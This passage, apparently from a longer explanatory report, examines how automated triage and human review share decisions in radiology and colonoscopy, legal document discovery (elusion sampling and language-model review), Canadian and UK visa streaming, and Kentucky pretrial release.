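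Other designs, called cognitive forcing functions, try to make people think before they accept an answer, for example by asking them why the AI might be wrong. *AI Watchdog* reports that they reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do in tasks with a single decision. But three versions failed in an experiment in which 373 participants assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly with people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who may need them most. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) adds that the versions that reduce over-reliance most also tend to frustrate users. A radiologist with a full worklist would probably be less patient than a participant in a half-hour experiment and start clicking through the questions, as clinicians do with unhelpful alerts.

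Warnings are easier to use. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that warnings made people less likely to adopt an AI's bias in experiments with invented diseases and tissue samples. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested more specific warnings on 72 trained physicians, again with errors in three of six ChatGPT recommendations. One group saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating from three other language models, shown with a red, yellow or green light. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

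This result is the most promising of these for language models, because a warning about a particular answer helps the doctor decide what to check. Such a warning is also close to selective prediction, except that the doctor still sees the doubtful answer. But the researchers inserted the errors themselves, and a second model can probably spot a planted error more easily than a mistake it would have made too. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so they may share many of their natural mistakes. Repeating the trial with ChatGPT's own errors would show how much of the gain remains.

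### Skill after the AI is switched off

If years of working with AI erode clinicians' own skill, the handoff gets worse while the software stays the same.

The main evidence for such a loss comes from Polish colonoscopy clinics that introduced AI to highlight possible polyps. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the detection rate in examinations without AI then fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a relative fall of about a fifth. These figures come from doctors' ordinary work rather than a survey.

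However, the study compared two periods and had no group of doctors who never used the AI. A heavier workload or a different mix of patients in the second period could have produced some or all of the fall. Also, if doctors kept the AI for patients who seemed more likely to have polyps, the unassisted examinations would find fewer even with no change in the doctors' skill.

A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was taken away. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

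| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the rise among inexperienced doctors while they used AI was statistically significant. For experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after using AI were 0.93 times the odds before, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The fall in the Polish study corresponds to a ratio of about 0.73. The Norwegian result narrowly rules out a loss that large but not a smaller one, though the two studies counted different things.

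The results for the inexperienced group are harder to interpret. These doctors gained more than a year of practice during the trial, which could have hidden some loss of skill. Three of the seven also performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. A trial that randomly assigned some doctors to work without AI throughout would deal with both problems, since both groups would gain the same practice and face the same changes in workload.

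In both countries, the AI assisted with whole examinations, and doctors still performed every one. Under rule-out, by contrast, a radiologist no longer sees the thousands of normal images that the software clears. Neither study can show how losing those images would affect a radiologist after five years.

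## Document review in lawsuits: discarding files by machine and sampling what was discarded

Lawyers have let software discard documents unread for more than a decade, and the other side in a lawsuit has good reason to object if the software discards too much. Before a civil trial in the United States, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a stage called discovery. The side holding the files must search them and hand over the relevant ones (lawyers call these "responsive"), except for privileged material such as advice from its lawyers. Most of the files are emails and other office documents, and there are often too many to read.

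In 2012, five women were suing the advertising group Publicis and its public relations subsidiary, MSL, for sex discrimination. MSL had about three million emails to search, and at its estimate of $5 a document, reading them all would have cost around $15 million. Andrew Peck's opinion in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe et al* (2012) allowed MSL to use software instead, and appears to be the first court opinion to approve the practice.

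### Technology-assisted review, step by step

The method is called technology-assisted review. MSL's version had five steps.

1. Lawyers read a random sample of 2,399 emails and marked each one relevant or not relevant.
2. They added emails that they had picked by judgment or found by keyword search, including some 4,000 from keywords that the women's lawyers suggested.
3. The software learned from these labels and scored every email from 0 to 100, with the likeliest to be relevant at the top.
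4. In each of seven further rounds, lawyers would check at least 500 more emails, and the software would refresh its ranking.
5. Lawyers would read the emails above a cut-off and hand over the relevant ones. Nobody would read the rest, except for another random sample of 2,399.

This is a rule-out system. Peck gave the example of a cut-off that leaves 20% of the documents for people to read, including 97% of the relevant ones. The machine discards the other 80%, so its coverage is 80%.

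A later version, continuous active learning, has no separate training stage. Reviewers read the top-ranked documents, the software learns from their decisions, and they stop when relevant documents become scarce. In 2014, Gordon Cormack, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, and Maura Grossman, a lawyer, compared ways of choosing the training documents. Tredennick summarises this as a comparison between random selection and methods such as keyword search and active learning. Starting with a keyword search and continuing with active learning found as many relevant documents with much less reading.

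### The elusion test

The elusion rate is the share of discarded documents that are relevant. Lawyers estimate it by reading a random sample of the discarded documents, much as a hospital could audit unread chest X-rays.

Suppose the software has discarded 900,000 documents, and lawyers have found 20,000 relevant ones among those they read. They draw 3,000 of the discards at random and find that 15 are relevant. The elusion rate is then about 0.5%, which means about 4,500 relevant documents remain in the pile. If $F$ is the number found, $D$ the number discarded and $e$ the elusion rate, then

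$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{F}{F + eD} = \frac{20{,}000}{20{,}000 + 4{,}500} \approx 82\%.$$

The 95% confidence interval for 15 out of 3,000 runs from 0.28% to 0.82%. The discarded pile could therefore contain about 2,500 to 7,400 relevant documents, and sensitivity could be anywhere from 73% to 89%. Smaller samples leave even more doubt. In an example from ACEDS's *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation*, finding 3 relevant documents in a sample of 1,078 is compatible with a sensitivity between 83% and 99%.

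If the lawyers find nothing in the sample, they can use the same limit as a hospital auditing X-rays, known as the rule of three. When a share $p$ of the pile is relevant, the chance of drawing $n$ documents and finding none is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a sample of 3,000 discarded documents contains no relevant ones, the elusion rate is therefore below about 0.1%, or 900 documents, with 95% confidence. A clean sample of 300 shows only that the rate is below 1%, or 9,000 documents. If the true rate were 0.5%, a sample of 300 would still contain no relevant documents 22% of the time, and a careless lawyer might report that the software had missed nothing.

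A poor search can also have a low elusion rate. In *James v. Cerebras*, the parties agreed on rules for reviewing documents with generative AI, and a judge entered the rules as an order in July 2026. According to eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026), the parties expected the elusion rate to be at most 3%. In the example above, a 3% rate would mean 27,000 relevant documents in the discarded pile and a sensitivity of 43%. If less than 3% of a collection is relevant, software could discard every document and still pass. This was true of one well-known set of test searches, in which between 0.3% and 1.5% of the documents were relevant.

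Sensitivity is the better measure, but it is harder to estimate precisely. Litigants argue about both the measure and the sample size. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a 2024 dispute described by the law firm Sidley, the plaintiffs wanted 98% confidence with a margin of two percentage points, and OpenAI wanted 95% with a margin of five. By the standard formula, those terms require samples of about 3,400 and 380 documents, respectively.

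### Relevant documents outside the discard pile

ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that sampling only the discards can overstate sensitivity, because the sample leaves out relevant documents that reviewers read and wrongly rejected. If reviewers reject a third of the relevant documents they read, then by the time they have found 20,000 they have rejected another 10,000. If the same people read the elusion sample, they would also miss a third of the relevant documents there, so the discard pile would hold about 6,750 relevant documents instead of the estimated 4,500. Sensitivity would then be about 54% rather than 82%.

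A 2018 protocol from an antitrust case over the price of broiler chickens was designed to catch such mistakes. It called for a sample of 3,000 documents: 500 that reviewers had marked relevant, 500 that they had marked not relevant and 2,000 that the software had excluded. Someone who knew the case well would read them all without knowing which group each came from. Otherwise, the reader would expect documents from the discard pile to be irrelevant, and automation bias could lower the measured elusion rate.

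Lawyers often run keyword searches before using the software, so files that match no keyword are in neither sample. Peck cites a 1985 experiment in which David Blair and M. E. Maron asked experienced lawyers and paralegals to search 40,000 documents about a train accident. The searchers thought they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents, but they had found 20% on average. If keywords let through 70% of the relevant documents and the later review finds 82% of those, overall sensitivity is 57%. Lawyers can account for the relevant files that keywords miss by also sampling the files that the keywords excluded.

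### How consistent are human reviewers?

All these calculations use someone's opinion of a document as the correct answer. A biopsy can show who was right about a mammogram, but no comparable test exists for a borderline email.

A 2010 study by Herbert Roitblat and colleagues had two teams re-read documents from a government merger inquiry. Peck's opinion quotes their finding that reviewers agreed on around 70% to 75% of documents. *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) gives the overlap for the same study as about 16%. Overlap is the number of documents that both reviewers call relevant, divided by the number that at least one does. Both figures can be true, because agreement also counts the documents that both reviewers reject. For example, if two reviewers each pick 18 documents out of 100 and only 5 are the same, they agree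 on 74 documents, 69 of which both rejected, but their overlap is 5 out of 31, or about 16%.

Overlap was between 30% and 35% in the other comparisons between professional reviewers that Cormack and Grossman list. When an archivist judged the same records twice, his two sets of decisions overlapped by 60% to 81%.

The best-known evidence that software could compete with human reviewers comes from TREC, a series of search evaluations run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Its Legal Track gave teams mock requests for documents and a large collection to search, which in 2009 held 569,034 emails. Grossman and Cormack (2011), in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*, analysed the 2009 round and concluded that two teams using software had done better than TREC's human assessors would have done by reading everything. On average,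 people working with the software had to read only 1.9% of the documents.

The advantage of technology-assisted review over manual review was mainly in precision, the share of selected documents that are relevant. JD Supra's *The Study That Proved AI Can Make The Legal Case* reports that the two approaches had similar sensitivity, and that manual reviewers missed 20% to 75% of the relevant documents. The results of two successful teams are also weak evidence of how an average law firm would do with an average product, and Grossman and Cormack cautioned that technology-assisted reviews are not all equally good. By 2011, several teams reached sensitivities "about as high as might reasonably be measured", according to the TREC overview quoted by CloudNine. Human judges disagree so much about which documents are relevant that a better search may not get a better score.

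### Language models as reviewers

A language model needs no labelled examples. A lawyer writes a prompt that describes what is relevant, and the model judges each document against it. In the *Summer 2026 eDiscovery Pricing Survey* (Robinson, 2026), 18 of the 23 respondents who priced both generative AI review and review by lawyers put AI review in a lower price band per document.

Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* describes a 2026 test by the law firm Redgrave on 45,004 documents from the archive of the opioid maker Mallinckrodt. Relativity aiR, a language-model tool, found 88% of the relevant documents. A 24-person team using an older Relativity tool that learns from labels found 64%. The test scored both against an expert's reading of 1,000 random documents. Only 73 of those were relevant, but the confidence intervals (78% to 94% for aiR and 52% to 75% for the team) do not overlap.

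Cormack and Grossman obtained the data and found that the headline result came from comparing two different tasks. All of the language model's selections counted, while the older tool's counted only if a contract lawyer also judged them relevant. The gap between the two tools disappears when they are compared under equal conditions.

| | Sensitivity if the software's selection is final | Sensitivity after contract lawyers' check |
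|---|---|---|
| Language model | 88% | 59.5% |
| Older tool with labels | 97.2% | 64% |

With either tool, recall fell by about 30 points when people checked the documents it had passed to them. The older tool's 97.2% recall before that check is less impressive than it looks, because the tool passed on about three-quarters of the documents. An elusion test on the unread documents would not have detected the loss from the human check.

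The contract lawyers may not have been wrong. They rejected 34% of the documents that the expert called relevant, but the expert also rejected 61% of the documents that they called relevant, so they seem to have had different ideas of what the case was about. At its stricter setting, the language model overlapped 42% with the expert, compared with 32% for the contract lawyers, perhaps because the prompt's author happened to think more like the expert. Better instructions might have closed much of the gap for the contract lawyers, but nobody tested this.

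Cormack and Grossman also ran their own method, which learned from 2,000 of the contract lawyers' decisions and roughly matched the language model. They are defending methods they developed, while Keeling, in *Results Are In*, presents Redgrave's findings on Relativity's blog. Both sides used the same single case, a famous one. A language model trained on years of news about the opioid lawsuits may do worse on an obscure contract dispute.

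### Where to stop

MSL wanted to stop after reviewing the top 40,000 emails, which would have cost $200,000. Peck called this a "pig in a poke" because nobody yet knew how many relevant emails would fall below that cutoff. The plaintiffs then complained that the protocol set no limit on how many relevant emails the final sample of discards could contain. Peck declined to set one in advance. He reasoned that a single "smoking gun" in the sample might justify retraining the software, while several emails that repeated known facts might not matter.

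Both sides had a point. Stopping at a fixed budget takes no account of what the review missed, but a party that chooses its standard after seeing the results can argue that whatever it achieved was enough. As a compromise, the broiler chicken protocol treated a sensitivity of around 70% to 80% as consistent with an adequate review, but made the final judgment depend on what the missed documents contained.

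Cost can guide the decision too. At MSL's $5 a document, reading all 900,000 discards in the earlier example would cost $4.5 million and yield 4,500 relevant documents, or $1,000 per relevant document. Relevant documents cost less to find just below the cut-off, because the ranking puts the documents most likely to be relevant first. Reviewers can track how many relevant documents each batch contains and stop when the next one would cost more to find than it is worth to the case. This resembles Chow's reasoning about the slope of errors against rejections. Cormack and Grossman object that Redgrave's language-model tool offers only two usable cut-offs, strict and liberal, and no principled way to choose between them.

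A party that draws a new sample after each batch and stops at the first passing result will tend to stop too early, because some samples pass by luck. It should confirm the result with a fresh sample after stopping.

Courts also have to consider more immediate matters, such as deadlines. In *FTC v. Uber*, the Federal Trade Commission asked a judge in July 2026 to raise Uber's sensitivity target from 75% to 85%. The judge refused because Uber's documents were due in 11 days (eDiscovery Today, *Random Sample of Training Documents Granted by Court*, 2026), and did not decide which target was right.

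### What the other side gets to see

MSL promised to show the plaintiffs every non-privileged email its lawyers labelled for training, including those marked irrelevant. Peck said this openness had made the software easier to approve. His 2015 opinion in *Rio Tinto PLC v. Vale, S.A. et al* approved another protocol that the parties had agreed on. *When the AI Is the Reviewer* (Berman, Ghavi and colleagues, 2026) quotes the opinion's statement that it was by then "black letter law" that courts would let a party use such software on its own documents. How much the party had to reveal remained unsettled. In *Hyles v. New York City* (2016), Peck refused to make the city use technology-assisted review at its opponent's request, because the side searching its own files chooses the method.

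In the summer of 2026, four federal judges dealt with disclosure within about ten days, and the results varied widely.

*Schulte v. LinkedIn* went furthest in the searching party's favor. LinkedIn used Relativity aiR to make the final decision on 204,444 documents, and people checked samples from each category. Strictly speaking, this is no longer selective classification, because the software decides every document. A firm could restore the reject option by having people read the documents the tool labels "marginal". According to ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR*, the plaintiffs never challenged the software's role. They asked for the elusion estimate and error rates, and the judge refused because they had not identified a specific deficiency in what LinkedIn handed over.

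This is difficult for the plaintiffs, because only LinkedIn can measure the elusion rate and they need evidence of a gap before they can see it. In *Court greenlights generative AI for document review*, Peck (2026), now a lawyer in private practice, regards the ruling as an extension of his own from 2012, but it gave the plaintiffs far less disclosure than MSL had offered. They could get evidence by collecting relevant emails from elsewhere, such as their own inboxes or another company's files, and counting how many also appear in LinkedIn's production. If only 30 of 50 do, the search probably missed a lot, although such emails are not a random sample.

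The judge in the Uber case was more willing to let the opponent check rejected documents. Uber's reviewers had marked about 10% of documents relevant, and the FTC thought they were being too narrow. The judge ordered Uber to hand over 300 random training documents that the reviewers had marked irrelevant. Even this small sample is useful because relevant documents were fairly common. If the FTC agreed with all 300 decisions, the rule of three would put the share of rejections that were wrong below 1%, and the reviewers would have missed at most about 8% of the relevant documents in the training set. A year earlier, in a different case described in JD Supra's *2026 eDiscovery Guidance from 2025 Cases*, a court had let Uber audit a sample of its opponents' decisions.

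In a case about the administration of class-action settlements, Judge John Bates allowed technology-assisted review only under a protocol agreed in advance. He required validation because discovery would otherwise be a "black box", as eDiscovery Today's *Court Agrees with Plaintiffs on Most Disputed Items* (2026) reports. The most detailed order, in *Cerebras*, requires the parties to disclose the AI model, every prompt and any later change to a prompt, and to check a random sample of the discarded documents.

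The next round of disputes is likely to be about prompts. With older software, an opponent could inspect the labelled training documents to see what the lawyers had counted as relevant. A language model has no such documents, so the prompt is the best record of how the lawyers defined relevance. Berman and colleagues advise lawyers to treat prompts as confidential work product, which would leave an opponent with neither training documents nor prompts to inspect. But Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) describes a ruling on prompts that an expert witness's team had used to choose which documents she would read. The judge held that the prompts were subject to disclosure because they were part of the basis for her opinions, though nobody had kept a complete record of them.

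## Visa and bail decisions: fast tracks for low-risk cases and review by officials for the rest

Governments use software to sort visa and bail cases much as hospitals use it to sort medical ones, settling low-risk cases quickly so that officials have more time for the rest. Visa applicants may never learn that software sorted their applications, whereas a company in a lawsuit can at least ask a judge how its opponent's software searched for documents. Mistakes are also harder to count than in medicine, because nobody can observe whether a refused visitor would have gone home on time or a jailed defendant would have come to court, while a missed cancer usually shows up eventually.

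### How Canada sorts visitor visas

Applicants for a Canadian visitor visa must be both eligible and admissible. They are eligible if they meet the visa's requirements, including that they will leave on time. Admissibility covers matters such as security, criminal record and health. The immigration department, IRCC, began using software to sort online applications from China and India in 2018 and added a model for all other countries in January 2022, according to its *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026).

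*Using Machine-Learning to Triage Canada's Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (Nalbandian, 2021) describes the process, based on interviews with public servants. Rules written by experienced officers first send officers any complex applications, such as those that suggest a criminal record or involve a child travelling alone. A model then sorts the others into three tiers.

| Tier | Who decides eligibility | Who checks admissibility and makes the final decision |
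|---|---|---|
| 1, simple | The software, which can only approve | An officer |
| 2, medium | An officer | An officer |
| 3, complex | An officer | An officer |

The model is a decision tree, a series of either-or questions about the applicant. Each path through the questions ends in a group of similar past applications, and the officers' decisions on that group determine the applicant's tier. *Fair Process* (Tao, 2025), a law thesis that uses records released under access-to-information law, reports that the model for China had 5 rules for Tier 1 and 159 for the other two tiers. Tier 1 required an approval rate of 99%. Tier 3, the worst tier, was built around a refusal rate of 40%, so an applicant in it could still be more likely to be approved than refused.

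This is a rule-out system for only half of the decision, the applicant's eligibility. An officer makes the final decision on every application, so coverage of whole cases is zero. But IRCC instructs officers not to revisit a Tier 1 applicant's eligibility unless their other checks turn up something relevant, so usually no person considers whether the applicant will leave Canada on time. By contrast, IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* lists the electronic travel authorisation, which most visa-exempt air passengers need, and the emergency scheme for Ukrainians as programmes in which some approvals involve no officer.

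Nalbandian rightly worries that the instruction encourages officers to accept the software's approvals without knowing whether they are right. IRCC checks the approvals by sending 10% of Tier 1 applications every day to officers who assess them in full without knowing that the software has approved them. From the launch until February 2020, officers agreed with the software 99% of the time. This check is better than asking officers to glance at each approval, which would use up much of the time saved and might catch little, as with the rapid review of cleared slides in the Manchester cervical-screening trial.

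The blinding makes this audit stronger than most in hospitals. Still, a 1% disagreement rate means officers would have refused about 100 of every 10,000 applicants the software approved. Some of those refusals would be mistakes, since two officers can disagree about the same file. IRCC also tracks misconduct by admitted visitors, which tests the approvals more directly.

However, the audit can find only people whom the software approved too readily, not people in Tiers 2 and 3 whom officers wrongly refused.

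### What officers can work out

Canada requires departments to publish an impact assessment for automated systems of this kind. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reports that, according to the visitor visa assessment, officers don't know the sorting rules and receive no information about the software's analysis. Tao points out that this arrangement is flawed because an officer who receives an application for an eligibility assessment can infer that it probably isn't in Tier 1.

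Suppose officers would refuse 20% of all applicants, and half of the applicants are in Tier 1, where officers would refuse 1%. They would then refuse 39% of the others. An officer who knows that an application is outside Tier 1 can therefore correctly infer that it is more likely than average to be refused, but should ignore this when deciding. The model sorted the application using facts that are also in the file, so an officer who weighs those facts and then adds suspicion because of the tier counts the same evidence twice. Clinicians in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues also seem to have changed their judgments when a model declined to give a score.

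The blind audit makes the inference slightly less reliable. If 500 of 1,000 applications are in Tier 1, the audit sends 50 of them back to officers. The officers then assess the eligibility of 550 people, 9% of whom the software had approved.

IRCC says it trains officers not to treat the lack of an automatic approval as a reason to refuse. IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* adds that officers still approve most of the applications the tool sends them for visitor records, which let people extend a stay. Neither point shows whether officers refuse more people than they would without the sorting. IRCC could test this by giving some officers a random mix of all three tiers and comparing their decisions on Tier 2 and 3 files with those of officers who rarely see Tier 1 files.

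### Faster checks and more refusals

IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) reports that the software makes the eligibility check on simple files 87% faster, and puts spending on this kind of analytics at about C$15 million over five years. IRCC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* reports that the department has since used such automation to assess more than 7 million applications across its programmes.

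Applicants may notice much less difference. Tao describes a 2023 audit of a similar system for sponsored spouses, in which automated and manual cases took almost the same time. When an application waits months in a queue, cutting one step from ten minutes to one barely shortens the total wait.

Canada has also been refusing a larger share of applications for temporary residence. Singh, in Business Standard, reports that it refused 50% in 2024, up from 35% in 2023. For visitor visas, the 2024 figure was 54%. The software doesn't easily explain the rise, because it can't refuse anyone and had covered every country since early 2022. Canada was also trying to reduce the number of temporary residents. Immigration lawyers blame automation for some of the growing backlog in the Federal Court, while the minister's office told CJME that no single factor explains the increase.

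The rise in refusals creates a problem for the model, because a decision tree trained on more lenient years will keep approving people by the old standard until somebody retrains it. Immigration News Canada reports that IRCC dropped training data from before 2024 for a newer model that handles study permit extensions, because the rules had changed. The blind audit should catch this kind of drift, since officers applying the new standard would start to disagree with the model's approvals.

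### A moderate impact, on paper

The impact assessment is a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about precautions. Only nine of the risk questions call for a long answer. The visitor-visa system was rated level 2 of 4, "moderate", and IRCC rated its effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact". IRCC's *Q-1772* (2023) lists the seven assessments the department had published by then, all at level 2. They include one for the Ukrainian scheme, in which some approvals are fully automatic, and one for a tool that only looks for fraud patterns. A scale that gives such different systems the same rating is not much help in deciding which of them need closer supervision.

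IRCC treated visitor visas as fairly low-stakes. Tao objects that this overlooks people who need a visa to reach Canada and claim asylum, and Nalbandian gives the example of someone who wants to visit a dying relative. The National Research Council reviewed the method and called it "excellent", but Nalbandian notes that the council is part of the government. The council also suggested trying more complex models, but IRCC kept the decision tree because people can follow how it reaches a result. A staff member told Nalbandian that less transparent models had performed only slightly better.

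Applicants can't see that reasoning because IRCC keeps the rules secret to prevent fraud. Das and colleagues studied 3,227 Reddit posts about Canadian immigration and found people comparing bank balances and waiting times to guess what officers wanted. Only about 5% of the posts dealt specifically with visitor visas, so the study is better evidence of how applicants reason than of how many are confused. Lawyers interviewed for New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* said that applicants have no formal way to challenge their assigned tier, and that no simple note in their records shows whether software sorted the application.

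One of those lawyers, Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed, also cites internal figures suggesting that officers spend less than two minutes on each temporary application. If so, the short review time may matter more than how the software sorts applications. The 99% agreement rate would also be weaker evidence, because the audit would mostly show that the software approves people whom a hurried officer would also approve.

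Much of the public argument is about a different tool, Chinook, which displays many applications in one spreadsheet and offers standard wording for refusals. IRCC says it contains no AI. The lawyer Mario Bellissimo told Daily Hive about a case where the reasons for refusal had the same timestamp as the processing of the application, which made him doubt that anyone had really reviewed it.

Courts have mostly declined to examine what happened before an officer signed a decision. In *Haghshenas*, a judge found that an officer, not Chinook, had made the decision, according to the International Bar Association's *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*. In a later case, the Federal Court of Canada overturned the refusals of an Iranian student and her son as unreasonable, but found nothing unfair in the use of the tool. Meurrens Law's *Artificial Intelligence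 and Canadian Immigration* explains that another judge held in 2024 that using algorithms does not in itself breach fairness. A refused applicant can therefore win because the written reasons are poor, without learning how the application reached the officer.

### Red, amber and green in the UK

From 2015 or earlier, the British Home Office's streaming tool marked each visa application red, amber or green and showed officials the rating. *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge*, published by the challengers' barristers at Monckton Chambers, says that people of "suspect" nationalities received higher risk scores. Officials examined these people's applications more sceptically, took longer over them and were much more likely to refuse them.

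The visa tool did not decide any applications itself, so it belongs with the systems that determine how much human review each case gets. Extra review usually helps a patient in breast screening, but it can hurt a visa applicant, because an official who searches harder for reasons to refuse will find more of them, including some bad ones.

Those refusals can then appear to justify the rating. For example, two nationalities, one rated green and the other red, might each have 1,000 applicants, 100 of whom don't qualify. Officials who give the green group a quick look catch 50 of the 100 and refuse nobody else. Officials who study the red group closely catch 90, but also refuse 45 of the 900 who do qualify. The refusal rates are 5% and 13.5%, although the same number qualify in each group. If the Home Office uses refusals to update its risk scores, the red group will look nearly three times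 as risky and stay red.

The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, and the legal group Foxglove took the Home Office to court over its visa streaming tool in June 2020. They argued that the tool was discriminatory under the Equality Act and irrational under common law (UK Human Rights Blog, *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review*, 2020). On 3 August, government lawyers wrote that the Home Office would stop using the tool pending a redesign. Euronews' *UK to stop using racist visa algorithm after legal challenge* (2020) gives 7 August as the date this took effect. The Home Office did not accept the allegations. It withdrew the tool before any ruling (Trendall, *Home Office halts use of visa algorithm after legal challenge*, 2020), so no court decided whether such ratings are lawful.

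Less is known about a later Home Office tool, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases, which recommends people for officials to consider for enforcement action, such as removal from the country. The campaign group Privacy International obtained documents about it through freedom-of-information requests and published them in 2024. The documents indicate that officials have to explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one. The Home Office says that the tool follows fixed rules and that a person reviews every recommendation. But if accepting a recommendation takes less work than rejecting it, busy officials have a reason to accept it whatever the facts of the case. Requiring a short explanation for a random sample of acceptances would reduce that incentive and show how carefully officials had read the files.

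### Release without a judge in Kentucky

After an arrest in the United States, a judge normally decides whether the defendant can go home before trial and on what terms. The judge may release the defendant on a promise to return to court, or require bail, a sum of money that the defendant loses by not returning. Defendants who can't pay stay in jail.

Kentucky's administrative release programme lets some defendants leave jail with no bail and no bond hearing. To qualify, according to the Kentucky Court of Justice's *Pretrial Release Outcomes*, a defendant must be rated low or moderate risk by a risk assessment, must not face a charge listed as a public safety concern, and must never have missed court or broken the terms of an earlier release. A judge decides all other cases. The programme began in 2015 and became mandatory for most misdemeanours (minor offences) in 2017, according to the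 Kentucky Center for Economic Policy. In April 2020, the state's supreme court temporarily extended it to many non-violent, low-level felonies.

This is a rule-out system in the strict sense, and its effects on people are unusually well measured. Albright (2025) found in *No Money Bail, No Problems?* that the programme cut the total hours that low-level arrestees spent in detention by 43%. The rate of missed court appearances rose by 3.3 percentage points, and the rate of rearrest before trial rose by 0.7 points, though the rise in rearrests could be due to chance.

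For every 1,000 arrests, that is about 33 more people who missed court and perhaps 7 more rearrests. Part of the increase was unavoidable. People in jail can't miss a court date or be arrested again on the street, so any policy that releases more people will raise both figures, however well it chooses them. The question for Kentucky is whether the jail time saved justifies the additional missed appearances, some of which text-message reminders might prevent at very little cost.

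### Judges who ignore the score

Kentucky had already tried leaving the decision to judges. A 2011 law required them to consider a risk assessment and made release without money bail the default for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. Megan Stevenson, in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), found that judges changed how they set bail, but that releases rose only slightly and the change faded as judges returned to their old habits. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) similarly reports that in Kentucky and Virginia together, the tools recommended less jail for a large share of defendants, but incarceration hardly changed.

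In Kentucky, a risk score had a large effect under administrative release, where the score alone was enough for people to be released, and a small effect where a judge had to agree. The two policies are not directly comparable, because administrative release covers less serious charges.

Judges do give recommendations some weight. In an earlier paper, Albright compared Kentucky cases with and without an explicit recommendation and found that a lenient recommendation made lenient decisions more common in borderline cases. Albright argues that the recommendation protected judges from blame. A judge who releases someone who then commits a violent crime may end up in the newspapers, but nobody hears about a defendant who spent a month in jail and would have come back to court if released.

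The best experiment took place in Dane County, Wisconsin, where Kosuke Imai, James Greiner and colleagues tested the Public Safety Assessment. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes the design. The assessment uses age and eight facts about criminal history to score the risks that a defendant will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A separate set of guidelines turns the scores into a recommendation. The case number determined whether the judge saw the scores and recommendation, which made the assignment effectively random, and the judge was free to ignore them.

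In the early data, seeing the assessment had little overall effect on judges' decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. The true effect may be somewhat larger, because a judge who sees the scores in half of all cases can learn what drives them and apply the same logic to the other half, which would shrink the measured difference. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) used data from this trial to simulate how judges' biases can change the effect that such an experiment measures.

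### Are the overrides any good?

A judge who overrides a recommendation may know something the score leaves out, such as a threat described in the police report. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), by Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang, found that 90% of the judges studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. They seemed to make more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked and to react less to dramatic recent events.

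Judges who override release recommendations at random can do more harm than good. Suppose that releasing someone who then commits a crime or misses court is four times as bad as jailing someone needlessly. By the same reasoning as Chow's rule, jail then makes sense only when the chance of such misconduct is above 20%. If 10% of the defendants recommended for release would commit misconduct, a judge who jails 20 of them at random would, on average, prevent 2 cases of misconduct and needlessly jail 18 people. To do more good than harm, the judge would have to pick defendants who are more than twice as risky as the group's average.

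This failure is the opposite of the automation bias that researchers have found among clinicians. The usual remedies for automation bias could make this failure worse, because telling judges to be sceptical of the score would presumably lead them to override it more often.

Some courts may still do better by allowing overrides. A later analysis of the Dane County trial, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), found that the assessment did not make judges' decisions on cash bail more accurate, but that following the algorithm alone would have been less accurate than leaving the decision to judges. The studies covered different courts and measured performance differently. Dane County's recommendations also depended on the guidelines that translated scores into bail terms, so a poor result may be due more to the guidelines than to the scores. To know whether its own judges' overrides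 help, a court would need to measure their results.

Judges' bail decisions are hard to evaluate because no one can observe whether a jailed defendant would have missed court. Researchers have to estimate this, for example by comparing strict and lenient judges who receive similar cases. *Triage Score* (2026) uses a newer randomised trial in Utah where researchers have all the information the judges had, including the police's written explanations of arrests. These explanations help researchers distinguish judges who spotted a real danger from those who were merely strict.

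### When does a human step count?

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects, with exceptions for contracts, consent and specific laws. European regulators say in their guidance that an agency can't avoid this rule by having someone approve whatever the software produces. They say the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the outcome, and must consider all the relevant data.

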